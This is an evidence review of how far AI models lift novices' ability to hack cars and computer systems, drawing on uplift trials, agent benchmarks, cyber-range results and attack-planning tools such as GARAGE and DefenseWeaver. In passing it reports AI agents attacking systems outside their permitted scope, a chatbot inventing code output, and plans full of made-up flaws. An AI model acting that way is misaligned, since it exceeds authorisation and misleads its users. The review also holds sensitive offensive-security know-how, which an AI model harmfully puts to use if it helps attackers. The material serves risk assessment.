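Researchers should judge success by what the hardware on the test bench does, such as whether a lock opens, because that is harder to misjudge than a participant's own account. An AI model can produce a fluent, detailed report that a control unit has accepted a command when it has not, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. Asking novices whether AI helped them would also partly measure their confidence.

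### How many people a trial needs

For such a trial, uplift is the difference between two success rates:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The difference between novices' scores with and without AI is a more useful measure than the ratio, which can make a small change look large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Accuracy more than tripled, but the difference was about 12 percentage points, and novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

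Suppose the true success rates on the car bench are 20 percent without AI and 50 percent with it. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where there is none (the significance level) and want at least an 80 percent chance of finding a real one (the power). With p₁ for the success rate without AI, p₂ for the rate with AI and p̄ for their average, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

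n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5 and an average of 0.35, the two terms in the square brackets are 1.32 and 0.54. The square of their sum is 3.46, and dividing by 0.09 gives 38.4, so each group needs 39 people. If each of the 78 participants had a bench for a week, the study would take eight weeks with ten benches.

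That is manageable, but the number rises quickly with a stricter significance level or a smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a significance level of 0.5 percent when a study claims a new effect, which would take 66 people per group. A rise from 1 to 5 percent could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying, but detecting it would take about 285 people per group even at the usual 5 percent significance level.

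Cheating makes a trial less sensitive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that people in the control group may use AI at home after a session or swap tips with people in the other group. If one in five of the control group cheated this way and performed as well as the AI group, the control group's success rate would rise from 20 to 26 percent, and the trial would need over 60 people per group to detect the smaller difference. The standard also notes that incentives may strongly affect performance. A participant paid by the hour may give up on a task that a thief would keep working on.

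Some researchers think this statistical effort is misplaced. After running volunteers through a draft protocol, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". On this view, regulators don't currently need a single yes or no, and researchers learn more from a detailed description of how AI changes what people do. Close observation would help to explain why people get stuck at the CAN bus, for example. But a few well-described successes can't show that AI made the difference, because some of those people might have succeeded without it. Researchers can also record the sessions of a trial that is large enough for statistical testing.

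### Benchmarks, forecasts and incident counts

Trials are slow and expensive, so most evidence about AI and hacking comes from other methods.

| Method | What it can show | How it misleads about novices |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI caused more novices to succeed | Tests one model on one bench, with access and equipment supplied |
| Agent benchmark | What an AI agent can do by itself | Experts set up the task, and the agent may remember the answer |
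| Expert forecast | A reasoned guess about attacks nobody can safely test | Experts may misjudge both novices and future AI |
| Incident count | What attackers did in the real world | Rarely records the attacker's skill or use of AI |

An agent benchmark sets an AI agent a fixed list of tasks and counts how many it solves. Its great advantage is that researchers can repeat it soon after a new model comes out. The biology trial, by contrast, tested models from mid-2025 but appeared in February 2026, so it gives little direct evidence about the models people use now. Repeating a benchmark exactly can still be difficult, because AI companies change their services. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) lists this among the limits on rerunning its experiments.

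Well-known car attacks are convenient test cases because their details are public, but a model may have read the solutions in training and score well from memory rather than skill. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* deals with this by testing agents on flaws that were not public. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models to plan attacks on cars, using four famous cases, including the Jeep. They removed each case from the reference material the models could search and left the car's make and model out of the question. These are sensible precautions, but a model that had read Miller and Valasek's paper might still recognise the Jeep from its network layout. Pi and colleagues also had an AI model grade the plans, so a plan could score well without being tried on a car.

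The larger gap is that no novice takes part. Experts choose the target, connect the tools and write the instructions, all of which a novice would have to do alone, so a benchmark can overstate how much an agent would help a novice. It can also understate this, because a person who notices that an agent is repeating itself without making progress can restart it or suggest something else. Without a trial, nobody knows which effect is bigger.

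Expert forecasters try to fill this gap with judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a template for turning benchmark results into estimates about attackers. The estimator imagines a model that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task but none harder. They are given the rate at which a certain kind of attacker succeeds at one step of an attack without AI, and they estimate how often that attacker would succeed with the model. The template includes a reminder that people spend time troubleshooting a model's errors and may not catch all of them.

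Estimating step by step makes the reasoning easy to check, but small errors compound. Suppose an attack has four steps, and success at one doesn't affect the chances at the next. If AI gives a novice a 70 percent chance at each step, the chance of completing the attack is 24 percent. If the true figure is 60 percent per step, the chance of completing it is only 13 percent, so overestimating each step by ten percentage points nearly doubles the final estimate.

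Forecasts about AI also become outdated quickly. According to the NIST summary, Sonalker thought in 2023 that "hobby hackers" might lack the expertise and resources to create and train AI for hacking, so the main danger would come from competitors, criminal networks and hostile states. This was a fair point about training a model, but it became much weaker once hobbyists could pay a monthly fee to use a capable general model.

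Counts of real incidents avoid guesswork about what people could do, but they seldom record who was responsible. VicOne, a car security company, analysed 610 automotive incidents and found that attacks increasingly spanned office systems, backends and vehicles at once. That could reflect AI, better organised gangs or more connected cars, and VicOne sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat looks. Counts of reported flaws are even less direct evidence about novices. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a study of 413 flaws reported in automotive software between 2022 and 2024. The study found that flaws had shifted since the previous decade from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services. Researchers find most such flaws, so part of the shift may come from where they chose to look.

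Incident counts can still be good evidence if there is a comparison group, such as claims for other makes in the case of the Kia and Hyundai thefts. A similar comparison might work for AI. If attacks that need only skill and a laptop became much more common after capable agents went on sale, while attacks that need special equipment did not, AI would be a plausible cause. Arrest and court records could then help show whether the new attackers were beginners or experts working faster.

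## How much does AI help unskilled people hack ordinary computer systems?

Most research on AI and hacking has used websites, servers and office networks, so claims about cars are often extrapolated from those systems. In trials from 2023 and 2025, chatbots gave beginners only modest help, but by spring 2026 an AI agent could carry out, with almost no guidance, attacks that nearly everyone in the 2025 trial had failed to complete.

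Much of this research uses capture-the-flag tasks. These are practice exercises in which the attacker breaks into a deliberately weak system and retrieves hidden text, the "flag", as proof.

### Beginners with chatbots

*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024) describes a June 2023 experiment at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Four people, three of whom had never written code, spent a week on two series of tasks: finding hidden files and passwords on a server, and breaking into websites. For each task, they used either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, or Google and the pages it led them to.

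ChatGPT saved time when participants needed a single command and knew what to ask for. It helped less when a task had several steps, and the participants couldn't tell when it was wrong. In one of the hardest tasks, which required reversing some encryption, ChatGPT gave them code that did the steps in the wrong order, and it sometimes made up the output of code it couldn't run. One of its answers had 25 of 30 characters right, including those at both ends, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour following a wrong value.

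Four people are too few to show how large an effect is, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. The difficulty of checking answers still matters, because it affects beginners much more than experts.

Two years later, RAND ran a far larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three complete attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The other half had no AI.

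AI raised the share of novices who completed the easiest attack by 18 percentage points, and the share of participants with a technical background who did so by 5 points. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference. If 20 percent of novices could complete the easiest attack without AI, then by the formula given earlier, a trial would need about 99 novices in each group to detect an 18-point rise reliably. This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and only some of them were novices, so it was too small to settle whether an effect of that size was real.

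AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but didn't speed up every later step equally. If chatbots had the same effect on car attacks, more people would get started but few would get as far as attacking the brakes. Among participants who finished a task, AI made novices 2.2 times faster and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These figures were not significant either, and they exclude everyone who gave up.

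The models' safeguards also hindered the people using AI in the trial. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up three or more times. A model that refused less might have helped more.

### Handing the whole task to an agent

The RAND team soon gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

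Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what novices and fairly technical users could not in 2025. That is probably right for these tasks, but no beginner took part in the retest, and a beginner might not recognise a hung process or might stop the agent too early. One model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. Real attackers could benefit in the same way if a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in.

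The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they acted as agents instead of answering questions in a chat. The comparison can't show which change mattered more. The switch to agents probably mattered a good deal, because a chatbot user has to run each command, read the result and think of the next question, and the beginners of 2023 got stuck at these steps.

Some direct evidence comes from one beginner who used an AI agent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a computer science student, one of its two authors, who had about six years of work experience in IT but had never tried hacking. The student used an open-source hacking agent, mostly with Anthropic models from 2024 and early 2025. The paper compared the student's results on five tasks from an Austrian national contest with what 29 people who had tried the contest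 reported in a survey.

The student solved four of the five tasks, two of them faster than the survey average. Another took seven hours, compared with an average of under two, partly because the agent couldn't use a standard debugging program properly and the student had to do a calculation by hand. The student had not solved the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts, but only one of the four survey respondents who tried it had succeeded.

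These results provide little evidence about people with no technical background. They also don't isolate the effect of AI, since more than half of the survey respondents used AI in their own security work. The student's account of what helped is more informative. Before the study, the student hadn't known how or where to start on such a task, and the agent supplied a list of possible approaches and an order to try them in. This fits the onboarding effect in the RAND trial.

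A much bigger comparison comes from a three-day contest held by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. News reports conflict on which teams benefited most. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73 percent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports big gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

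The contest results don't show which of these readings is right. Nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, so the teams with agents may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. A team's rank also doesn't directly measure what its members knew beforehand.

### What skilled people add to an agent

If an agent can do everything by itself, the user's skill no longer matters. The best test of this is *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a controlled trial. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, paired them by experience, and randomly gave one of each pair an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network, which had an internet-facing outer zone and three internal networks behind it. The researchers also let the agent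 attack the network once on its own.

| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Runs that got results on an internal network | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Average number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score (weighted by severity) | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person in either group, but it did not get past the outer zone. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together can do what neither can easily do alone. The difference between people with and without AI is convincing, but the comparison with the agent is weaker because it depends on a single run. Seven of the 20 people who used the same AI also failed to get past the outer zone, so an equally capable agent working alone would still fail about one time in three.

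The records of what people did are more useful. The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times in total, each about once every eight or nine minutes. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next.

Some of the participants' interventions took no expertise. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, which a beginner could quickly learn to do, and it found a way in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

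Choosing between targets took more judgement. One participant moved the agent from a website where it was making little progress to another, which turned out to lead to the internal networks. When the agent worked alone, it stayed with the first website, and none of its 22 findings there or elsewhere got it further in. A beginner might also have switched out of impatience, but would have had less idea which target to try.

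In one run, experience helped. A participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to find out why. The agent corrected its approach and eventually gained full control of an internal machine. Someone who had never run such an attack wouldn't have known how long it should take.

Every participant had tested systems before, so the trial mainly shows that AI lets experienced people get further in the same time. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the less experienced pairs gained more. They cite a study by Basque and colleagues on reverse engineering, a skill that matters a lot for car firmware. It found that the benefit of AI varied with the user's expertise and that unreliable answers could cancel that benefit.

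False results were a problem in the trial too. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from people with AI and roughly a fifth of those from people without it. That gap is small, but the people with AI submitted three times as many findings, so reviewers had far more to check. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI also ended up testing systems they didn't have permission to attack, compared with two of the people without it. A beginner would probably have even less control over which systems an agent touches.

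### Office networks and industrial equipment

Most capture-the-flag tasks are short, but an attack on a company or a car has many steps, and an attacker who fails at one of them may get nothing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that capture-the-flag tests tend to overstate what agents can do in the real world, and that agents remain weak at multi-stage attacks. Memorisation is one reason for the overstatement. One benchmark in the review detected 71 cases of models relying on memorised material, and success fell by 29 percent without those cases.

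AISI tests AI models on longer attacks using two practice networks, known as cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's office network, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the office attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but that it never completed the industrial one.

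A later version of the same model did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 it had completed the office attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office attack in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the industrial network was harder, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

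The industrial range is the closer comparison for cars, because in both a factory and a car the attacker has to get from ordinary computers to the controllers that operate machinery, which work differently and have their own message formats. On an office network, the attacker only moves between ordinary computers. The hard part of Miller and Valasek's work was a similar step, from the Jeep's infotainment unit to its CAN bus.

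The range results give little support to the idea that AI does badly at this boundary because models have seen less text about controllers than about websites. When the early version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, it got stuck on the ordinary computers, not the industrial equipment. The later version got through both.

The comparison is imperfect because the agent attacked everything over a network and never had to take a unit out of a car or read its memory chips. The ranges also start the attacker with a foothold inside the network, and nobody defends them. A real company may notice an intruder and shut them out long before step 32.

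Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, so its results showed what a beginner might be able to do later, not what one could do that spring. The RAND retest is better evidence of what beginners could do then, because it used models that anyone could buy. Models still varied widely in ability in August 2026, when Booz Allen's *The offensive frontier AI as the attacker* found that only one of 18 could carry out a full attack, though many could manage parts of one. Booz Allen, a US government contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, also found that the software connecting a model to its tools can greatly increase what the model can do. A beginner with a good model but poor software may therefore get much less out of it than these tests suggest.

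All these results also go out of date quickly. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of expert work. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, but if progress had continued at the February rate, this length would have nearly tripled between May and December 2026.

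In a smaller project, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a cloud computing system, and one found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could get at other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The search cost under £150, which an amateur could afford, but professionals set it up and judged its result.

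### A new flaw in the Linux kernel

The targets in trials and ranges have weaknesses that somebody put there, but when people look for a zero-day in widely used software, nobody knows in advance whether one exists. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a hard test because so many experts have already examined it.

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel's file-sharing code that attackers could reach over a network. Heelan ran the same request 100 times, and the model identified the flaw in eight runs.

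Heelan's contribution was large. The whole kernel was too big for the model to read at once, so Heelan selected part of the file-sharing code. Heelan then told the model to look for one type of error, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, and explained how the code worked and what an attacker might be able to do. A beginner wouldn't have known which code to choose or which type of error to look for.

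Running a model repeatedly can make up for some of its unreliability. At a success rate of 8 percent per run, 20 runs have about an 81 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. They would also produce many answers that miss it, and working out which ones to believe takes expertise or a way of testing each answer automatically.

How much a beginner needs an expert's judgement therefore depends partly on the target. A beginner can often tell whether an agent's attack on a running system worked, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. But if a model reads source code and reports a possible flaw, the beginner may not know whether the flaw is real. This would make an unguided agent more useful for attacking a live server than for studying firmware, unless the attacker also had the device to test on.

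Heelan's work dates from 2025, and 2026 agents need less preparation. In the RAND retest, plain instructions were enough. But those tasks came with a target and a known goal, so the retest doesn't show that a beginner could find a new flaw in a well-studied program.

### What criminals have done with AI

Happe and Cito reviewed reports, published up to June 2025, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described people they had caught misusing their models. Across all the reports, criminals and state-backed groups used AI to work faster, but not to invent new methods of attack. They used it to look up information, much as they would with a search engine, to write and correct malicious software, and to produce text for phishing.

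That has little bearing on beginners, who can use an old method as long as AI can carry it out for them and the target hasn't fixed the weakness. Sperisen and colleagues make this point about "script kiddies", attackers who can only run programs that somebody else wrote. These people used to depend on a more skilled programmer for the program, but Claude Code can now write and run one for them.

More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the pattern has changed since those reports. In under a year, the share of malicious users whom the company rated medium or high risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of its study period to 56 percent in the second. The growth came mainly from people who used AI for later stages of an attack, such as stealing passwords from a machine they had already broken into and moving on to other machines. Anthropic says that only the most technically sophisticated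 attackers could once work across every stage, but that this is no longer true.

This is the strongest sign from real attacks that the skill barrier has fallen, but it is indirect. The risk rating depends heavily on what people used the AI for, so it could also rise if skilled criminals gave the AI more of their work. The figures cover only misuse that Anthropic detected, and they don't show how many of the attacks succeeded.

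Criminals could also buy ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, instead of using AI to write it. Hamin and Scott noted in early 2024 that groups already sold it as a service, sometimes with the servers needed to run it. ChatGPT refused direct requests for ransomware, and people who did get useful code from it had to understand how ransomware works. A beginner with money was better off buying the finished product, as car thieves do when they buy relay devices.

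Phishing was different because it depends more on good writing than on technical knowledge. Hamin and Scott cite two 2023 studies in which AI-written emails fooled fewer people than human-written ones. The humans in both studies either had experience of such deception or followed a proven method, so the studies compared AI with experts. For an unskilled criminal, or one who doesn't speak the victim's language well, the fair comparison is with the email they would have written without AI.

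The evidence on real crime has the same gap. An AI company can see what a user asked for and what the model did, but it rarely knows what that person could have done without the model.

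## What have experiments with AI on vehicle systems found?

Most experiments with AI on vehicle systems show what specialists can do with it. Language models have planned attacks, written test programs and answered questions about car security, sometimes very well. None compared novices who had AI with novices who didn't, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about unskilled attackers.

### HackerGPT

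"The Dark Side of AI", a 2024 conference paper by Yusuf Usman and colleagues, is one early source for the claim that AI makes car hacking easy. They developed an experimental model called HackerGPT. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, describes it as a customised model that writes attack scripts for vehicle systems. Cybersecurity News' article on the work, *The Dark Side of AI*, reported that the model could write and run attacks by itself, an ability that "drastically lowers the technical barrier" for criminals.

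The experiment described in the article doesn't support that claim. The CAN bus, Bluetooth system and key fobs were all simulated. The researchers ran hundreds of tests comparing how quickly language models and traditional scripting could produce attack code, and found that AI cut the average time to exploit a flaw by over 70 percent. This is evidence that AI makes attacks faster, but the article doesn't mention novices.

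Simulation also removes much of the difficulty, because a simulated car accepts whatever messages its programmer chose. Miller and Valasek spent a year working out the messages that two real cars accept. The article is promotional, too, and presents an invitation to write for a linguistics journal as a sign of the paper's importance.

Even a real time saving of 70 percent might not change an attack's rating. A job that took nine days instead of 30 would still score 4 points for elapsed time on the car industry's scale, because both times fall between a week and a month.

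Security professionals were using chatbots for similar work at about the same time. VicOne's *Harnessing Python and ChatGPT for Automotive Security Research* also recommends a free program that finds the codes used to diagnose a control unit. A beginner could already download that program, so a chatbot that wrote another one would give them little extra help.

### What models know about cars

Chatbots will probably give a beginner good answers to factual questions about car security. Scarano, Mannella and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs models’ knowledge of automotive cyberthreats benchmarking autoISAC framework*, tested five models on 25 questions about known attacks. The questions came from a database kept by Auto-ISAC, the car industry's group for sharing information about threats. The models averaged 91.2 percent, while 17 academics and industry experts averaged 64.7 percent. Claude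 Sonnet 4 got every question right.

The gap is less impressive than it looks. Fifteen of the questions were true-or-false and ten were multiple-choice, so guessing every answer would yield an average score of about 40 percent, which is what the lowest-scoring expert got. Eight of the 17 experts rated their own knowledge of cars as low, although one of them tied for the best human score. The questions also drew on well-known published attacks, including the one on the Jeep, and descriptions of these were probably in the models' training data.

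Making sense of a real car's data is also much harder than recognising a correct answer. To test whether models could do it, Chen, Deevi and colleagues (2026), in *CAN-QA*, turned recorded CAN traffic into 33,128 questions. Each question came with a short stretch of messages and asked about something measurable, such as whether the stretch contained more than 30 different message types. Seven small open models scored 47 to 59 percent on true-or-false questions, where guessing would get about 50 percent, and 25 to 40 percent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

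The models did best on questions that needed simple counting or comparison with a fixed limit. Three of them scored between 83 and 95 percent on true-or-false questions about whether and where the traffic contained attack messages. But the text they read labelled those messages, so they may have relied more on the labels than on recognising attacks. On multiple-choice questions about whether a message's contents had changed unusually, the same three scored about 12 percent, worse than guessing.

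These results probably understate what an attacker could get from AI in 2026. Chen and colleagues chose models small enough to run inside a car, and the models had to answer directly from the text. An AI agent could write a short program to count the message types and would rarely get the number wrong. Just five worked examples raised one model's true-or-false score from about 59 to 69 percent.

The questions are also about patterns in the traffic, such as timing and repetition, while an attacker most needs to work out which message unlocks the door. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* comes closer to that task.

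*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) tested whether two AI models could match a car's sensors and moving parts to messages on a newer version of the CAN bus. Both models were given a program's source code and a shortlist of possible signals. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched them correctly, while a Llama model that can run on a company's own computers got most of them right but was less precise. An attacker usually has neither the code nor the shortlist, and would have to start from recorded traffic or firmware copied from the car.

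### GARAGE and the limits of planning

Pi and colleagues tested GARAGE, an attack-planning system, on four famous cases. Their tests are the closest thing to direct evidence about which parts of a car attack AI can take over. GARAGE works in four steps.

1. **Building a knowledge base.** Pi and colleagues collected 12,786 publicly listed software flaws, which they selected using the lists of open-source software that Hyundai Mobis, Volkswagen and Kia publish. They added 140 documents about security events, including technical reports, blog posts and transcripts of talks. Language models extracted the parts, flaws and attack methods from this material and recorded how they were connected.
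2. **Retrieval.** The user supplies a description of a car's control units and networks. The system finds documents about similar attacks and looks up flaws linked to the car's parts.
3. **Attack-graph generation.** A language model combines the retrieved material with the description of the car and writes an attack graph, which is a plan showing how each step leads to the next.
4. **Evaluation.** Another model compares the plan with the documented attack and scores it out of 100.

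The main score penalises early mistakes heavily. Up to 60 of the 100 points depend on how much of the plan works before its first broken step:

points for completeness = 60 × (value of the steps before the first broken one ÷ total steps)

A valid step counts as 1 and a partly valid one as 0.5. If a plan for the eight-step Jeep attack has two valid steps and then a broken one, it gets 60 × 2/8, or 15 points, even if the last five steps are perfect.

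Eight models each planned the four attacks ten times, making 320 plans. The three proprietary models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, averaged 59 points. The other five, which anyone can download and run, averaged 39. They were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-coder, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of GPT-OSS.

| Car | Way in | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i3 | Mobile network, Bluetooth or USB | 66.4 |
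| Mercedes-Benz W177 | Dashboard unit or telematics unit | 47.1 |
| Nissan Leaf | Bluetooth | 39.2 |
| Jeep Cherokee | Mobile network | 33.9 |

The plans were strongest at the beginning and the end. Across all 320 plans, the models were at least partly right about how to get into the car 95 percent of the time and about how to affect its functions 99 percent of the time. They were at least partly right about how to get their own code to run only 15 percent of the time.

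Pi and colleagues call this an "automation boundary": models can write high-level scenarios, but the details of carrying them out need a human expert.

The hard step in the real Jeep attack was replacing the software on a second chip. Claude included a valid version of that step in five of ten plans and Gemini in four, while the other six models never did. No model fully worked out how to keep control of the infotainment unit after a restart, which depended on how the unit stored its files.

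GPT-5.2 had the highest score on the BMW but did poorly on the Jeep, because nine of its ten plans relied on an ordinary web connection where the Jeep had a different service. Plans from Claude and Gemini nearly always had the correct service, possibly because those models had memorized the published attack.

The boundary is partly a result of the test, which gave the models only text and no way to examine firmware or try anything on a control unit. In the Nissan case, the right answer involved a flaw in Bluetooth software specific to that car's infotainment system, and a human expert couldn't have named it from a network description either. The experiment therefore shows that a person or program has to study the actual device, but not that an AI agent with a copy of the firmware would fail. No people attempted the same task for comparison.

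Pi and colleagues attribute the differences between the cars mainly to how well their knowledge base covered each attack. That explanation is doubtful because they measured coverage from the grades given to the models' own plans, so high coverage and high scores would tend to go together anyway. Also, when they repeated the experiment without retrieving anything from the knowledge base, the average score was 47.8, compared with 46.6 with retrieval. The models seem to have relied on what they had learned in training.

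Retrieval is still useful to carmakers because regulators want to see the evidence behind each step. An attacker doesn't need that evidence and could ask the model without retrieval. The most expensive model cost about nine cents per plan.

A beginner would have more trouble with the errors and could spend days looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. About 77 percent of the plans contained at least one invented element, such as a flaw number or a communication protocol. The rate ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-5.2 to 95 percent for Qwen3-coder.

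Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded all the plans, including its own, which could have biased the scores, though two other models ranked the plans similarly when they graded half of the cases. The cars date from 2014 to 2018, and newer cars have stronger protections. The AI models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may help attackers more.

### Attack plans tested on real cars

Tests of DefenseWeaver, the risk-assessment tool that carmakers already use, went further than those of GARAGE because professional testers tried the tool's plans on real cars. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, the tool starts with a detailed description of the car's hardware, software and connections, and the user chooses where an attack should start and what it should achieve.

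The tool then uses GPT-4 in three roles. The first proposes ways to attack each component, the second joins them into complete routes and sends back any that don't fit together, and the third scores how feasible each route is. The tool uses a route's hardest step to score it on each of the industry's five factors. This suits car attacks better than the rule in *Graph of Effort*, which uses the lowest step.

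The researchers used it in four industry projects, each on a different car. In two projects they looked for ways to disable a door control unit, in another for ways to install unauthorised software through the update system, and in the fourth for ways to unlock a car with a contactless key. Testers working with the carmakers confirmed 11 attack paths, which the companies have since fixed. The paper doesn't report how many of the tool's suggestions failed, so a success rate can't be calculated.

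The two door projects are the most informative. Both cars had the same basic layout, in which the infotainment unit connected to a gateway that connected to the door unit, but the tool proposed different attacks for them. One car's gateway ran outdated software with a known flaw, while the other's had newer software but an exposed connection meant for engineers. Some human experts treated the two cars as nearly the same and missed that connection.

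Those experts were seven car security professionals with three to 12 years of experience. They wrote their own attack plans for the four cars, a drone and a ship's navigation system, then scored the plans from 1 to 4 without knowing that AI had written some of them.

| Quality of the plan | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
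| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36 minutes |

This is good evidence that AI can match specialists at thinking of ways to hack into a car. The AI's longer, more detailed plans may have looked better partly because the experts spent only about half an hour on each of theirs, but a novice couldn't have produced a comparable plan in that time.

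A novice with the same tool would still have needed detailed information about the car and the skill to carry out the attacks. The carmakers supplied descriptions of their systems, down to software versions and engineers' connections, which an outsider would have to discover by taking the car apart. For both door units, the attacks included copying out the firmware and reverse engineering the check that protects it from unauthorised changes. GPT-4 suggested these steps, but skilled testers carried them out.

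### Programs that test control units

Other tools help turn an attack plan into working code. In *STAF*, Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models a diagram of possible attacks and had them write programs to test whether each one would work. Their system looks up relevant information, writes the tests, checks them and rewrites any that fall short. A test that does something the car should block has found a weakness, so an attacker could use the same program.

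Without the system, GPT-4.1 produced nine tests, which scored an average of 7.2 out of 10 for relevance, completeness and whether they would run. With the system, it produced 60 tests, 22 of them distinct, and the average rose to 9.1. Only the relevance and completeness scores improved, as the score for whether the tests would run was 9 out of 10 in both cases.

DeepSeek-V3 did worse. Its score for whether the tests would run fell from about 4 without the system to 0 with it, although its tests became more relevant. The researchers examined only three scripts for each version, so the exact scores are unreliable, but the difference between the two models is large.

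When scoring the scripts, Khule and colleagues took off points for relying on a guess, such as a message number that nobody had confirmed for that car, because the test could then fail without any warning. A specialist would suspect the script, but a beginner might conclude that the car was secure and give up, or run the same useless test again.

Specialists supplied STAF's extra material, which included a private library of tests from AVL, an automotive engineering company, and models of how control units respond to diagnostic commands. A novice would have something closer to plain GPT-4.1, which could write programs that ran but covered fewer of the possible attacks.

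In *LLM-Powered Fuzz Testing of Automotive Diagnostic Protocols*, McShane, Celik and colleagues (2025) used AI for a more specialised tool, a fuzzer, which sends a device large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. Random inputs are usually a waste of time because a control unit rejects messages that don't follow the diagnostic protocol, the rules for communicating with a mechanic's tester. A good fuzzer produces messages that the control unit will accept but that are unusual enough to expose a mistake.

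Building a fuzzer normally takes knowledge of the protocol, the network and the device. McShane and colleagues built theirs entirely by prompting an AI model, and compared it with a commercial fuzzer. They first taught the model the structure and limits of the protocol, so they had to know which facts mattered and whether the model had understood them. A newer agent could probably find and read much of that information itself, which would remove part of the researchers' advantage over a novice.

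A fuzzer's user also has to interpret the results. If a control unit stops responding, the cause could be a serious security flaw, a harmless restart or a loose cable. Telling these apart takes experience with the device, and turning a crash into an attack usually takes further work.

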